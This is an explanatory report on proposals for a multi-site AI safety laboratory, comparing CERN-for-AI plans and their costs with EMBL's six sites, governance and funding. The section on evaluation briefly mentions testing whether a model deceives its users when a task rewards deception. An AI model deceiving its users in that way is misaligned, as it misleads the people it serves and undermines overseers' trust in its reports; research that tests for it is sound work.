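# Multi-site scientific institutions as models for a distributed AI safety laboratory

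## What a distributed AI safety laboratory would be

A distributed AI safety laboratory would be a research organisation, or a formal group of them, that pursues one research agenda from several sites, each a permanent location with its own staff and facilities. AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of ends their makers never intended. The companies that build the most capable systems do a large share of it. Since at least 2022, academics and think tanks have proposed that governments also pay for a laboratory, usually an international one, and some of them would spread it over more than one city. Institutions of this kind already exist in Europe and Canada for molecular biology and academic AI research.

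### Three kinds of safety research

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers feed the model data and repeatedly adjust the weights until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand or can simply read it off the weights, so even the model's builders have to investigate how it behaves.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internals. Researchers record the activity inside a model as it works, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and watch how the model's behaviour changes. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose staff produced a version of their model Claude that tried to steer every conversation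 towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers need the model's weights to do this work, because a customer who sends questions to a company's servers sees only the answers. The field draws on physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists as well as computer scientists.

Sources differ on how much compute (specialised processors and time on them) interpretability research needs. Juijn and colleagues think that further progress requires a great deal, while Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that such research may not require the latest models. Both could be right, because a team may need many processors even to study an old model. Outside the companies, compute seems to be a tighter limit than access to models. According to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how the field might organise itself, independent researchers and small organisations mostly lack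 the resources to go beyond models of about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Far larger open-weight models, which anyone may download, have been available for years.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and what it will do. Testers might check whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and whether it deceives its users when a task rewards deception. The staff must include people who know the danger being tested, because a machine-learning engineer alone cannot judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. The hard part is getting access to frontier models, the most capable at a given date, which evaluators need because tests on last year's model reveal little about this year's hazards. Chatham House would also give evaluators the training data and other material on each model's design. It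 notes that some tests may require a copy of the model, which a company has commercial reasons to refuse.

Other researchers develop training methods that make models safer. Some improve how models learn from human feedback. *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up report published by the Centre for Future Generations in January 2025, gives other examples, such as model designs with mathematically provable limits on their outputs. To show that a method works, a team has to train one model with it and a comparable model without it, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because a method may fail as models grow. This takes more compute than the other two kinds of work. It also requires weights that the team is free to change and engineers who can keep thousands of processors running together.

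### What the proposals say about location

*International AI Institutions*, by the Institute for Law & AI, sorts proposals for new international AI bodies into seven models, including joint research. Most proposals for joint research borrow the name of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share equipment none of them could afford alone, but the name does little to specify what form the new body would take. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, announcing a debate on the idea in *CERN for AI*, asked whether the goal was a centralised facility, a distributed network or a cooperative funding mechanism.

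Juijn and colleagues propose an institution with a single talent hub, where the researchers would work together, and between one and five separate compute hubs. They ask for €30–35 billion over three years. Their estimate comes to €31.5 billion: €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, €5 billion for the connections between them, €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical plant, €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year each, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other operations. More than three-quarters of the money would go on hardware and buildings. The institution would train its own large models to develop trustworthy AI, so its budget is a poor guide to the cost of a laboratory that mainly tested and analysed other people's models.

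They argue against scattering the money because of the demands of both hardware and recruitment. Processors in a large training run constantly exchange data at high speed, and distance degrades that exchange until the run wastes too much of the hardware. They estimate that a campus of 40,000 superchips could still match the training runs that leading companies were preparing in 2024, and five such campuses would make up the 200,000. They cite as a warning a European programme in which 16 states share less than €100 million to train models in their own languages. They also argue that top AI researchers are so scarce, and already so clustered (55 per cent in the United States and Britain, by one count), that Europe must gather its own in one place to compete. They concede that a decentralised institution could have more diverse opinions and be more willing to experiment.

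The argument about machines is sound for large training runs but much weaker for other work. Most evaluations and interpretability experiments fit inside one data centre, so teams in different cities can run them in parallel. The argument about people relies on Silicon Valley, where start-ups benefit from a dense local market for staff and capital. A public laboratory with a settled staff may gain less from such a market.

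The Centre for Future Generations moved partway towards a distributed model in *Building CERN for AI*. A central facility would house sensitive programmes and those that need a team to stay together for years. For the rest, programme directors would fund and coordinate groups at partner institutions across Europe for five to seven years at a time, following the model of the American defence research agency DARPA. The think tank acknowledges that part of the appeal is political, because more countries would host some of the research while the central facility could still go to the best location.

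*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, proposes that states other than the United States and China pool their existing and planned computers. It focuses more on building frontier models than on safety research. The pool would include the German supercomputer JUPITER, with its 24,000 processors, the French machine Alice Recoque and five planned European "gigafactories" of more than 100,000 AI chips each. The partnership would also "call home" leading researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited come from or work in countries outside the two leading powers. That count includes people who have never left, and it does not measure how many of the others would return, or to which city. The chip total also needs caution, because chips spread across five countries cannot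 be treated as one machine for a single training run.

Several designs favour a single site. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a joint project that would bring frontier training runs into one facility. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposes a multilateral institute with a laboratory at an established academic institution. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for operating rules and decisions. That precedent concerns containment rather than location, though containment is presumably easier with fewer buildings to guard. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and works together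 on designing highly secure data centres and on safety research.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* proposes starting without a facility, with small groups of basic scientists, applied scientists and people in governance. Each group would work on a narrow problem, such as one assumption in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. As the groups multiplied, neighbouring ones would join up until they could act as a single scientific enterprise. This network would eventually need shared infrastructure too, and the essay concedes that academics are currently unlikely to mobilise across disciplines. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier doubts that a CERN for AI in one common location would work. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research that scientists do elsewhere.

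### The dispute over whether to build one

Critics fear that a laboratory would distract from binding rules. A government that funds research can claim to be acting on AI risk without requiring anything of companies. Chatham House raises a similar worry that focusing on technical fixes to models could draw effort away from regulation, accountability and public engagement. It adds that some harms appear only when a system is used in a particular way, and that a laboratory may struggle to address them.

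The value of a laboratory depends largely on whether companies lack the knowledge to reduce the dangers or only a reason to do so. If they lack only a reason, the main need is enforcement, and another research centre would change little. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliable, companies cannot comply with a law that requires it. Juijn and colleagues hold that the knowledge is missing, and conclude that the European Union cannot rely on regulation alone. Chatham House has doubts about a laboratory but allows that it could complement treaties, standards bodies and domestic law, while insisting that it could not replace them. The Future of Life Institute proposes combining regulation with joint research. Under its plan, an international agency would let countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices, and would also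 supervise the release of models from the joint facility.

A government could in principle do both. But the reply leaves open how much political attention a project costing tens of billions would take up, and Frazier's preference for research ahead of regulation is the order the critics fear. A smaller laboratory focused on evaluation would avoid part of this problem, because regulators need tests that can measure dangerous capabilities in order to limit them.

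Another doubt is that the laboratory might be too far from the AI companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the project might not get access to the companies' models and could draw safety researchers away from the places where those models are developed. Chatham House likewise warns that researchers who move away from the companies may lose the ability to monitor risks on the ground. A laboratory with several sites could put one near the companies, which would make everyday contact easier but would not by itself give the laboratory access to their models.

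Chatham House also worries about cost and delay. CERN's largest accelerator took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. Computing clusters should be faster to build because builders can add processors in modules, but a new institute would still compete for scarce chips.

### Why planners consider several sites at all

Some researchers will not move because they have posts, students and families where they are, so a laboratory that requires everyone to work in one city loses them. Juijn and colleagues report that 71 per cent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there. They offer this as evidence of a brain drain, but it also means that most stay. The figure does not measure how many would move to another European city for a better laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations counts London, Zurich and Toronto as major AI centres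 whose countries should be founding members, and no single hub would be close to all three cities.

Governments that contribute money want something in their own country in return. Juijn and colleagues see this as a risk. Competing national interests, and the difficulty of finding enough clean electricity in one place, tempt states to put some computers in every participating country, and hard political compromises have already made scattered investment the norm in Europe. The later blueprint also takes this pressure as given, and tries to direct it towards work that can be done at distant sites.

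Existing facilities are another reason a laboratory might be spread across several cities. *Compute for Good* recommends that the European Union use its AI Factories, a programme that expands public supercomputers for AI work, as a pilot for a future CERN for AI. This would save years of construction, but it would also tie the laboratory to places that governments chose for other reasons, and to modest equipment. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues counted some 32,000 AI chips across Europe's eight shared supercomputers, most of an older generation.

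These reasons concern feasibility and don't imply that the science itself goes better in several cities than in one. The proposals support that claim mostly by analogy.

### Three questions for each case

Institutions that have worked from several cities for years offer better evidence, provided one asks the same things of each.

Sites can divide a field by subject, duplicate one another's work, or run equipment that all the others use, and the choice determines how often people in different cities need each other.

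On control of money and appointments, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that member states set strategy and managers make daily decisions, because countries with a say over individual programmes might favour their own industries.

The same blueprint proposes keeping the research coherent with "systems engineers", technical staff who follow the work of all the programmes and connect it to practical needs. It notes that DARPA spent 7–9 per cent of its research budget on such people in 2017, which suggests that an institution has to pay for coherence.

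The three institutions differ in how centralised they are. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is the most centralised, a single organisation that employs its own scientists at six sites. Canada is in between, with three separate AI institutes, Mila, Vector and Amii. The research organisation CIFAR coordinates their research and recruitment but does not manage them, and it called them its partners in *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018). ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is the least centralised, a network that admits groups of researchers while their universities and institutes continue to pay them. AI researchers called for its creation in an open letter that How We Get To Next reported.

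## How EMBL divides its work among six sites

EMBL studies how the molecules of living things work, from single proteins to cells to whole organisms and their surroundings. Leading scientists discussed an international laboratory for molecular biology at a meeting at CERN in 1962, and ten countries founded one by treaty in July 1974, according to EMBL's timeline. EMBL now has 29 member states. In 2025 it spent €358 million and had the equivalent of 1,990 full-time staff, fellows and trainees, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

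EMBL says it was conceived as a central hub that would strengthen science in every member country without taking researchers away from any of them. Its main laboratory opened in Heidelberg in 1978. EMBL has always worked in more than one city, because it began operations in Heidelberg and Hamburg in the same year.

A site's location can depend on a machine that cannot move, a service with its own users, a scientific specialty or an offer from a host state. More than one of these reasons applies to several of EMBL's sites, and the last column gives the one that best explains each location.

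| Site | Start | Work today | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg, Germany | 1974 | Headquarters, five research units, core facilities | A central laboratory for all members |
| Hamburg, Germany | 1974 | Structural and infection biology, X-ray services | A machine that cannot move |
| Grenoble, France | 1975 | Structural biology, instrument development | A machine that cannot move |
| Hinxton, United Kingdom | 1994 | Public data resources, computational biology | A service with its own users |
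| Rome, Italy | 1999 | Epigenetics and neurobiology | A scientific specialty, originally mouse biology |
| Barcelona, Spain | 2017 | Tissue biology and disease modelling | A host state's offer |

### Hamburg and Grenoble

Both sites specialise in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In one common method, researchers grow crystals from a pure sample of a protein, fire X-rays at a crystal, and work out the position of each atom from the way the rays scatter. The most intense X-rays come from a synchrotron, a ring hundreds of metres round in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light and give off radiation as magnets bend their path. A molecular biology laboratory is unlikely to build its own synchrotron, so biologists have to travel to an existing one.

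In 1969 Ken Holmes, who later co-founded EMBL's Hamburg site, was studying muscle fibres with X-rays from DESY, the German synchrotron in Hamburg. When he presented the work, EMBL's planners immediately added Hamburg to their list of "outstations", their name for sites outside Heidelberg. A formal agreement followed in 1975. The site now runs three beamlines (stations where experiments use the beam) at DESY's PETRA III ring, and EMBL opens them to many outside research groups.

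EMBL was originally drawn to Grenoble by a nuclear reactor. In 1975 it agreed with the reactor's operator, the Institut Laue-Langevin, to use the neutron beams, which reveal biological structures. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility came online on the same campus in 1994 and has since had a major upgrade, so EMBL's biologists got better X-rays without moving.

Other organisations run the reactor and both rings, while EMBL contributes the biology and much of the equipment around the beams. EMBL says its engineers have automated much of the work, partly with a crystal-handling system that scientists in Grenoble developed in 2008. These engineers need to be near the machine, but people who want the results can increasingly get them from elsewhere. In 2009 the Hamburg site carried out what EMBL calls the world's first remote experiment in small-angle X-ray scattering, a technique that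 shows a molecule's overall shape without requiring a crystal.

Grenoble's own research groups also depend less and less on the beams. A 2025 review by international experts found a notable shift there from X-ray crystallography to cryo-electron microscopy, which uses electrons to make images of frozen molecules. The microscopes are expensive, but they need no reactor or synchrotron, and EMBL has them in Heidelberg too. Grenoble still provides beamline services because the reactor and synchrotron are there.

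### Hinxton

The data resources began in Heidelberg, where EMBL set up the world's first central database of DNA sequences in 1980. Scientists could send their results to the database instead of submitting them to journals. As sequencing became faster, researchers in Heidelberg saw that the results would be of little use unless someone stored, annotated and published them all. In 1992 EMBL's Council, which represents the member states, voted to create a separate institute at Hinxton, near Cambridge. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened there two years later.

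EMBL-EBI now runs more than 30 data resources on genes, proteins, chemical compounds, biological images and scientific literature. They receive an average of 121 million requests a day, according to EMBL-EBI's *Highlights 2025* (2026). The requests came from 127 million internet addresses over the year, but this is a poor count of people because EMBL-EBI attributes a large recent increase to automated requests from AI systems. Still, the users plainly extend far beyond EMBL. Serving them gives the institute a purpose of its own, which it would lack as a support department for Heidelberg's biologists.

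EMBL-EBI does not need to keep its databases in Hinxton. In 2025 it moved backup web services, storage and other equipment from there to data centres in Harlow and Enfield, which will cut its power costs. Its staff have more reason to stay, because they have shared a campus with a large genomics centre since 1996, and according to EMBL's *Wellcome Sanger Institute* the proximity fosters close collaboration.

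British money also ties the institute to Hinxton by making it expensive to leave. The government is putting £80.7 million into the institute's data infrastructure between 2024 and 2030, and it and the Wellcome charity paid for a new building. This spending came long after the 1992 vote, so it cannot explain why EMBL chose the site.

### Rome and Barcelona

In 1994 EMBL's Council and its Director General, Fotis Kafatos, committed to a mouse biology programme with four research groups at Monterotondo, outside Rome. EMBL signed an agreement with Italy in 1999, and the site gained a dedicated mouse facility in 2003. In 2017 EMBL renamed the site and changed its subject to neurobiology and epigenetics, the study of how cells switch genes on and off without changing the DNA sequence.

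A research specialty ties a site to its location much less than a synchrotron does. EMBL could have studied mice in many cities, and once it had a building, animals and trained staff near Rome, it could move them to a different subject. There was some continuity, since mice are useful for research on both genes and brains, but the site has stayed open after the programme that justified it ended.

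The Barcelona site grew out of a partnership between EMBL and the Centre for Genomic Regulation (CRG), an institute in the city's biomedical research park. The partnership earned top marks in a general review of EMBL's partnerships. According to EMBL, the Spanish government then said it was willing to invest more and host a site, though EMBL dates the idea to 2005. The two sides signed an agreement in April 2017, and the first head started in May. By its fifth anniversary, the site had more than 70 researchers.

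EMBL also gives scientific reasons for the choice, including neighbouring institutes with complementary skills, a research hospital next door and the park's good imaging facilities. Many European cities could offer similar advantages, so Spain's readiness to pay probably mattered more. Like other EMBL sites, this one is funded by member states' contributions and competitive grants, but EMBL notes that Spain made a special contribution for the first years. In EMBL's announcement, Luis de Guindos, then Spain's economy minister, described the motive as an ambition to place Spain at the forefront of life-science research.

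Spain also had to offer EMBL a legal status. According to EMBL, all five host countries have signed agreements that give the laboratory and its staff certain privileges and immunities. In Barcelona, staff, fellows and their dependants need no visa, wherever they come from. This helps EMBL recruit worldwide, and a university department in the same building would not have this advantage.

### How unequal the sites are

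EMBL describes Heidelberg as its largest site. EMBL's *Research groups, teams and service facilities* lists 44 groups and teams there, compared with eight in Grenoble, seven each in Hamburg and Barcelona, and six in Rome. These counts exclude visiting groups and those starting in late 2026 or later. Heidelberg also has 14 service facilities, for work such as microscopy, DNA sequencing and protein analysis. Hamburg has four, Rome three and Barcelona two.

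Hinxton is harder to compare because most of its people run databases. It has at least ten research groups and about twenty teams for the data resources. *European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL)*, a 2024 summary by the British funding agency UKRI, reports about 110 groups in ten divisions across the whole organisation. The number of divisions matches Heidelberg's five research units plus one for each of the other five sites.

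EMBL's annual report breaks down spending by activity, not by city, but EMBL-EBI, the Hinxton site, publishes its own figures. In 2025 it had the equivalent of 646 full-time people, about a third of EMBL's total, and operating costs of €109 million, 30 per cent of EMBL's spending. Member states' contributions supplied 49 per cent of its funding, and research or service grants supplied another 35 per cent. Most of the rest was capital for buildings and data infrastructure.

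The institute spends 63 per cent of its money on scientific services and 9 per cent on research, while EMBL as a whole spends 27 per cent on services and 32 per cent on research. If both reports define the categories in the same way, Hinxton accounts for roughly 70 per cent of EMBL's spending on services and less than a tenth of its spending on research. Hinxton also has 46 per cent of EMBL's staff members but only 9 per cent of its PhD students.

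EMBL consists of a large research centre, a large data institute and four small specialist laboratories. Each small laboratory has only six to eight groups, too few to justify buying every instrument or employing an expert in every technique. Their scientists depend on services at other EMBL sites, and in return each small site can run something the others lack.

### A gene-editing service in Rome

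The Gene Editing and Virus Facility in Rome serves users from all EMBL's sites and from outside institutes. Its staff make mice and cell lines with a chosen change in their DNA, so that scientists can study what a gene does. They also prepare viruses that carry new genetic material into cells. Neil Humphreys has led the facility since 2018.

A project starts when a research group needs an animal or cell line that does not yet exist. The facility's specialists help to design the genetic material. For a mouse, a technician uses a fine injection rig to inject the gene-editing ingredients into a single-cell embryo, so that the change can pass to the cells that grow from it. The staff then check the result, and the research group can begin its own experiments. In one project, the team added the gene for a green fluorescent protein next to a particular mouse gene.

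When EMBL compiled its 2025 annual report, Humphreys had 26 internal and eight external projects under way. "Internal" covers all of EMBL, including Rome's own groups, and EMBL gives no breakdown by city. A fair number of the internal requests probably came from other sites, because if they had all come from Rome, its six groups would have averaged more than four projects each. This fits EMBL's description of the facility's users. The total indicates demand, but not how long groups wait or how often an edit fails.

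EMBL does not state in the annual report who pays for the facility's projects. Groups might pay a fee for each project, with outsiders perhaps paying more than colleagues, or the Rome site might absorb the cost. Fees may put off small groups with little money, while a site that bears the whole cost has a reason to serve its own scientists first. Anyone who wanted to copy the facility would have to choose an arrangement, and the number of projects doesn't show which would be best.

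The facility's capacity depends on skilled manual work. Each new mouse line takes more hours at the injection rig, and Humphreys already calls the work challenging with 34 projects. A database in Hinxton, by contrast, can handle another query with almost no extra labour. Shared services at a distributed laboratory can therefore differ greatly in how many distant users they can serve, even if each has a capable team. Humphreys and his colleagues relieve some of the pressure by running a yearly course for outside researchers who want to make edited cells or mice themselves.

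Other facilities also serve distant users. More than 3,800 people used EMBL's experimental services in 2025, and reviewers of the Grenoble site found that its advances in automation and sample preparation had helped groups across EMBL. According to UKRI, the core facilities exist because some methods are expensive to set up or maintain. That reasoning applies to users in the same building or in another country, provided that samples or data can be sent.

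### Partner institutes

EMBL's five host countries, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain, are also its five largest contributors, and together they paid two-thirds of the ordinary contributions in 2025. They also have the largest economies among the members and much of the research equipment, so the pattern does not prove that any of them secured a site by paying more. The other 24 member states help pay for EMBL's laboratories but host none.

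Some member states have a closer connection to EMBL through partner institutes. A partner is a national institution that agrees to work with EMBL and adopts parts of its way of running research. According to EMBL's *Institutional collaborations*, the scheme exists because member states wanted to see EMBL's strategy and operating model used in their own countries. A member state usually proposes the partnership. EMBL's management then negotiates with the institute, and the Director General decides without needing the Council's approval.

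A partner institute must be a national leader in its field, or aim to become one, and its research should complement EMBL's. EMBL encourages partners to recruit internationally and to replace their scientists regularly, as EMBL does under its own nine-year limit. But it requires them to accept regular international reviews that affect tenure and funding, according to *Integrating European Life Sciences*, a chapter of its programme for 2022–2026. EMBL acknowledges in the same chapter that staff turnover may be hard to establish in a national system. Where permanent posts are the norm, an institute that makes scientists leave offers them worse terms than its neighbours do.

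EMBL makes no net transfer of money to its partners, which must find their own funding. It provides expertise, exchanges services with them, and helps with recruitment and reviews. EMBL says it sometimes helps build the institution itself. Partners also benefit from EMBL's well-known name, which attracts applicants from abroad.

The largest partnership dates from 2007 and joins four molecular medicine institutes in Oslo, Umeå, Helsinki and Aarhus. In 2018 they had 25 research groups and about 600 people, almost as many as work at Hinxton. Their combined budget was nearly €60 million, which EMBL did not have to raise. EMBL believes that the partnership brought in money that research would not otherwise have received, but it does not compare the four institutes with similar ones outside the scheme, so this is hard to check.

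Elsewhere the arrangements vary. Three national institutions founded the Hungarian partner, which combines a European Union grant with considerable national funds. The partnership in Australia, an associate member, links groups at seven institutes. The newest partner is in Lithuania, where Vilnius University planned six international groups on genome editing, according to Go Vilnius' *Partnership Institute of European Molecular Biology Laboratory to be Opened in Vilnius*. The map in EMBL's 2025 annual report shows seven of these remote partnerships, none of them in a country with a site. EMBL's *Partnerships* lists only five, leaving out the Dutch and Polish ones, so the current number is uncertain.

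EMBL also forms alliances with institutions on or near its campuses. It usually initiates them, because both institutions want to share equipment. Its collaboration with the CRG in Barcelona continued after EMBL opened a site in the same research park, but each scientist there works for either EMBL or the CRG.

That separation distinguishes a partner from a site, even when the two share an address. EMBL employs the people at its sites and can change a site's purpose, as it did in Rome. A partner must be scientifically, operationally and financially independent before EMBL will sign an agreement with it. EMBL can advise the institute in Vilnius on hiring and help organise its reviews, but it cannot tell the institute to switch from genome editing to another subject.

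## How EMBL is governed and kept coherent

EMBL can change a site's purpose because one line of authority runs from its member states to its research groups. The states meet as the Council, which sets policy, approves the budget and appoints a Director General. The Director General manages all six sites through the heads of sites and research units. Group leaders work under those heads but run their own research programmes.

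### Votes in the Council

According to EMBL, each member state may send two delegates to the Council and has one vote, however much it pays. A state that owes two years' contributions loses its vote. The Council normally meets twice a year, usually in Heidelberg but sometimes at another site, such as Rome in November 2026.

The majority needed depends on the decision, and EMBL (2025) lists the requirements in the Council's Rules of Procedure. These are the most important:

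| Decision | Majority needed | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative scheme (the multi-year spending ceiling) | Every state present and voting | Yes |
| Changing the scientific programme | Every state present and voting | Yes |
| Amending the founding treaty | Every member state | Yes |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of states present and voting, with a further condition | No |
| Setting up groups or facilities outside Heidelberg | Two-thirds of states present and voting | No |
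| Appointing or dismissing the Director General | Two-thirds of all member states | No |
| Three-year scale of contributions | Two-thirds of all member states | No |

The indicative scheme caps what EMBL may commit or spend during a scientific programme, which normally lasts five years. Montenegro, which paid €48,000 in 2025, could block the scheme by voting against it. Abstaining would not block it, because the rules treat a state that abstains as not voting, and neither would staying away, as long as a majority of member states attended. A government with doubts can therefore let the scheme pass without endorsing it.

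The annual budget needs the support of at least two-thirds of the states present and voting. Those supporters must also pay at least two-thirds of all contributions, unless all but one of the states present and voting are in favour.

If all 29 states attend and only Germany votes against the budget, the budget passes with 28 votes, because the votes of all states but one are enough. Germany is the largest contributor, but the result would be the same even if it paid half the total.

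If France joins Germany in voting no, 27 states still support the budget, far more than two-thirds. But the budget fails, because those 27 pay only 65.6 per cent of the contributions, about €1.7 million too little, and two states have voted against it. If France abstains instead, the budget passes with the same 27 supporters. Only 28 states then count as voting, and when all but one of them support the budget, their share of the contributions doesn't matter.

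Germany and the United Kingdom could also block a budget together, but no other pair could. The ten states that each pay less than 1 per cent of the total could block one too, although together they pay just 2.4 per cent. Without their votes, a budget would have only 19 in favour, one short of two-thirds.

A single government can therefore veto the ceiling every few years, but not the yearly budgets beneath it. This should make budgets fairly predictable once the states have agreed a scheme, and it concentrates the hard bargaining in the periods when the scheme is renewed.

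### Contributions and budget

Ordinary contributions came to €161.7 million in 2025, according to EMBL. Germany paid 20.6 per cent, the United Kingdom 14.6, France 13.8, Italy 10.3 and Spain 7.2. The Council sets these shares for three years at a time and can adjust a state's share in special circumstances, which may include its income per head.

EMBL's total income that year was €373.6 million, somewhat more than it spent. Regular contributions, including Australia's, made up 44 per cent, external grants 19 per cent and special contributions 3 per cent. Most of the rest was "other receipts", which cover donations, course fees and the tax EMBL levies on its staff. Two-thirds of the spending went on staff.

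External grants totalled €72.7 million. The largest funders were the European Commission, the European Research Council, the Wellcome charity and the American National Institutes of Health. Each funder has its own priorities, so a laboratory that depended on such grants would find it hard to pursue a common plan. EMBL reduces this problem by giving every group some internal funding.

### How EMBL appoints and funds group leaders

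EMBL uses the same procedure to recruit group leaders at all its sites. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, a search committee interviews the candidates and recommends one to the Senior Scientists, then to the Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of experts from outside EMBL. The Senior Scientists have a statutory duty to advise the Director General on faculty appointments and promotions, as EMBL's *Senior Scientists* explains. The head of a small site therefore cannot appoint group leaders on local judgement alone.

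A new group leader gets a five-year contract with six months' probation. If the Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the work favourably, EMBL can extend the contract up to the nine-year limit. Most group leaders are in their first independent post, and EMBL has hired some only one year after they began postdoctoral work.

Core funding covers the group leader's salary, a technician, an average of two PhD students and a year of a postdoc's salary. A separate operating budget covers materials, travel and equipment. Together they support four or five people without outside grants. Leaders who win grants keep all their core funding.

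Groups use central services for free or pay only for materials. A group that needs laboratory animals, for example, pays for supplies but not for the staff who look after them. A young group leader therefore has little reason to buy equipment that a shared facility already has, and can start a project with a colleague at another site before any funder has approved it. EMBL credits this way of working with much of its productivity, but admits that the effect is impossible to quantify.

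### What connects the sites

EMBL plans its research in five-year programmes. Scientists and other staff draft each one, the Scientific Advisory Committee judges whether it is feasible and ambitious enough, and the Council approves it. The current programme, *Molecules to Ecosystems*, covers 2022 to 2026 and has seven overlapping themes, several of which span multiple sites.

Infection biology is one of the programme's themes. A group leader in Barcelona who studies malaria's effects on the brain's blood vessels co-chaired it, Hamburg specialises in infection, and scientists in Grenoble work on the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. The theme gives them a reason to meet, but it isn't strong evidence that they work together. EMBL describes the programme as "a broad guideline rather than a detailed directive", and a group can often fit research it already wanted to do under one of the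 themes.

In 2024, Rome and Hamburg were developing a service that requires them to depend more closely on each other. It combines detailed X-ray images of a tissue, made at Hamburg's synchrotron, with a map of which genes are active in each part of the tissue. Rome has no synchrotron, so the service needs both sites.

The PhD programme recruits for the whole organisation. In 2025 EMBL had 235 PhD students and took on 49 new ones from 2,949 applications. This helps small sites, because students who have never heard of a site's research may still apply to EMBL. But EMBL does not award degrees, so its students must also register with a university. The Rome site has an agreement with Sapienza University for joint degrees. In March 2026 a panel reviewing EMBL's training urged it to decide firmly whether to seek the power to grant degrees, as EMBL (2026) reports.

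EMBL also trains many people outside its own staff. In 2025 it ran 40 courses and 27 conferences, which drew 8,616 participants, and since 2023 it has hosted 15 senior scientists on long sabbaticals. These activities help member states that have no EMBL site, but they do less to connect the sites with one another because many of the events are in Heidelberg.

Shared postdocs link groups more directly. Of EMBL's 245 postdocs in 2025, 47 held EIPOD fellowships, which are for interdisciplinary research under more than one supervisor. These fellows bring one group's methods into another and give both leaders a reason to keep talking. Postdocs in one Heidelberg unit told reviewers in 2025 that those on EIPOD and a similar programme felt better connected than the rest, according to EMBL (2025).

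EMBL has since weakened this link by focusing the latest version of EIPOD on collaborations between an EMBL group and an outside group. When reviewers reported concern about the change in 2026, Anthony Hyman, the new Director General, replied that the scheme "had to evolve" but that he would look into restoring parts of the internal version (EMBL, 2026). An institution that must bring in grants has a reason to favour outside partners, even when its internal shared posts are working well.

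The heads of units and the Senior Scientists meet six times a year, in Heidelberg and at the other sites, so senior people from Heidelberg have to travel to the smaller laboratories too. The host unit presents its research, and groups with shared interests hold their own meetings alongside.

### What reviewers said about the smaller sites

Outside experts review each unit about every four years. EMBL's *Unit Review Summaries* lists reviews of Hamburg in 2015, 2019 and 2023, and of Rome in 2016, 2020 and 2024. A panel of ten or more people, including some members of the Scientific Advisory Committee, usually spends three days on the review while Council representatives observe. EMBL then publishes a summary with the Director General's reply. Because EMBL publishes the summaries itself, criticism in them is stronger evidence than praise.

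Reviewers thought highly of the science at all four small sites and found real cooperation between them and the rest of EMBL. Grenoble had many joint projects with other sites, especially Heidelberg (EMBL, 2025). Barcelona was very well integrated in its city and across the organisation, according to its latest review (EMBL, 2026).

The reviewers were more worried about size. The 2024 panel said that Rome, with six groups, had long had too few scientists for a lively exchange of ideas and techniques. EMBL had planned to add two groups, but Edith Heard, then Director General, agreed with the panel that this would not be enough and that the campus also needed other institutes (EMBL, 2024).

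The same concern arose in Hamburg in 2023, when inflation and energy costs had led EMBL to postpone hiring. The panel doubted whether the site could keep a critical core of group leaders. Three of them, including the head, were due to leave before the next review. Heard conceded there would be delays but said Hamburg was "not an isolated site", because its scientists could work with neighbouring institutes (EMBL, 2023).

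The panel had made a similar point about Hamburg's neighbours, and the contrast with Rome supports it. Hamburg's groups share a campus with the synchrotron and a centre for structural biology, and Barcelona's share a building with five other institutes. Rome has a unit of Italy's National Research Council next door, but Heard noted that it is also small. Heidelberg can provide a small site with services and training, but not with nearby colleagues.

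The 2025 panel advised the Grenoble site to hire groups whose work fits together, so that they make the most of shared equipment and expertise. EMBL's leaders promised to do so. The advice makes sense for a site with four research groups and three technology teams, though it narrows the range of people the site can hire.

Distance caused more practical complaints. Hamburg's PhD students and postdocs objected to a cut in the travel budget because many courses, conferences and collaborations took place in Heidelberg. Heard answered that group leaders could choose where to save and that fellows could apply for outside grants. This left the people furthest from headquarters to find money for travel to courses that Heidelberg students could attend without travelling.

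In Rome, young researchers complained of poor connectivity and no dedicated support for analysing biological data. Heard said that EMBL planned to hire a data scientist for the site, with links to a new data science centre serving all of EMBL. Similar problems arose also at large sites. In 2024, postdocs in Heidelberg's genome biology unit asked for stronger links with Hinxton on computational work, according to EMBL (2024), although much of that work needs no shared laboratory.

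Online teaching has helped since then. The 2026 training panel praised hybrid events for bringing all the sites together. It recommended that trainers rotate between locations or that EMBL use a "two-hub" format more often, presumably with people gathered at two sites at once. Ewan Birney, who had led EMBL until a few weeks earlier, welcomed the suggestion as a way to integrate the smaller sites.

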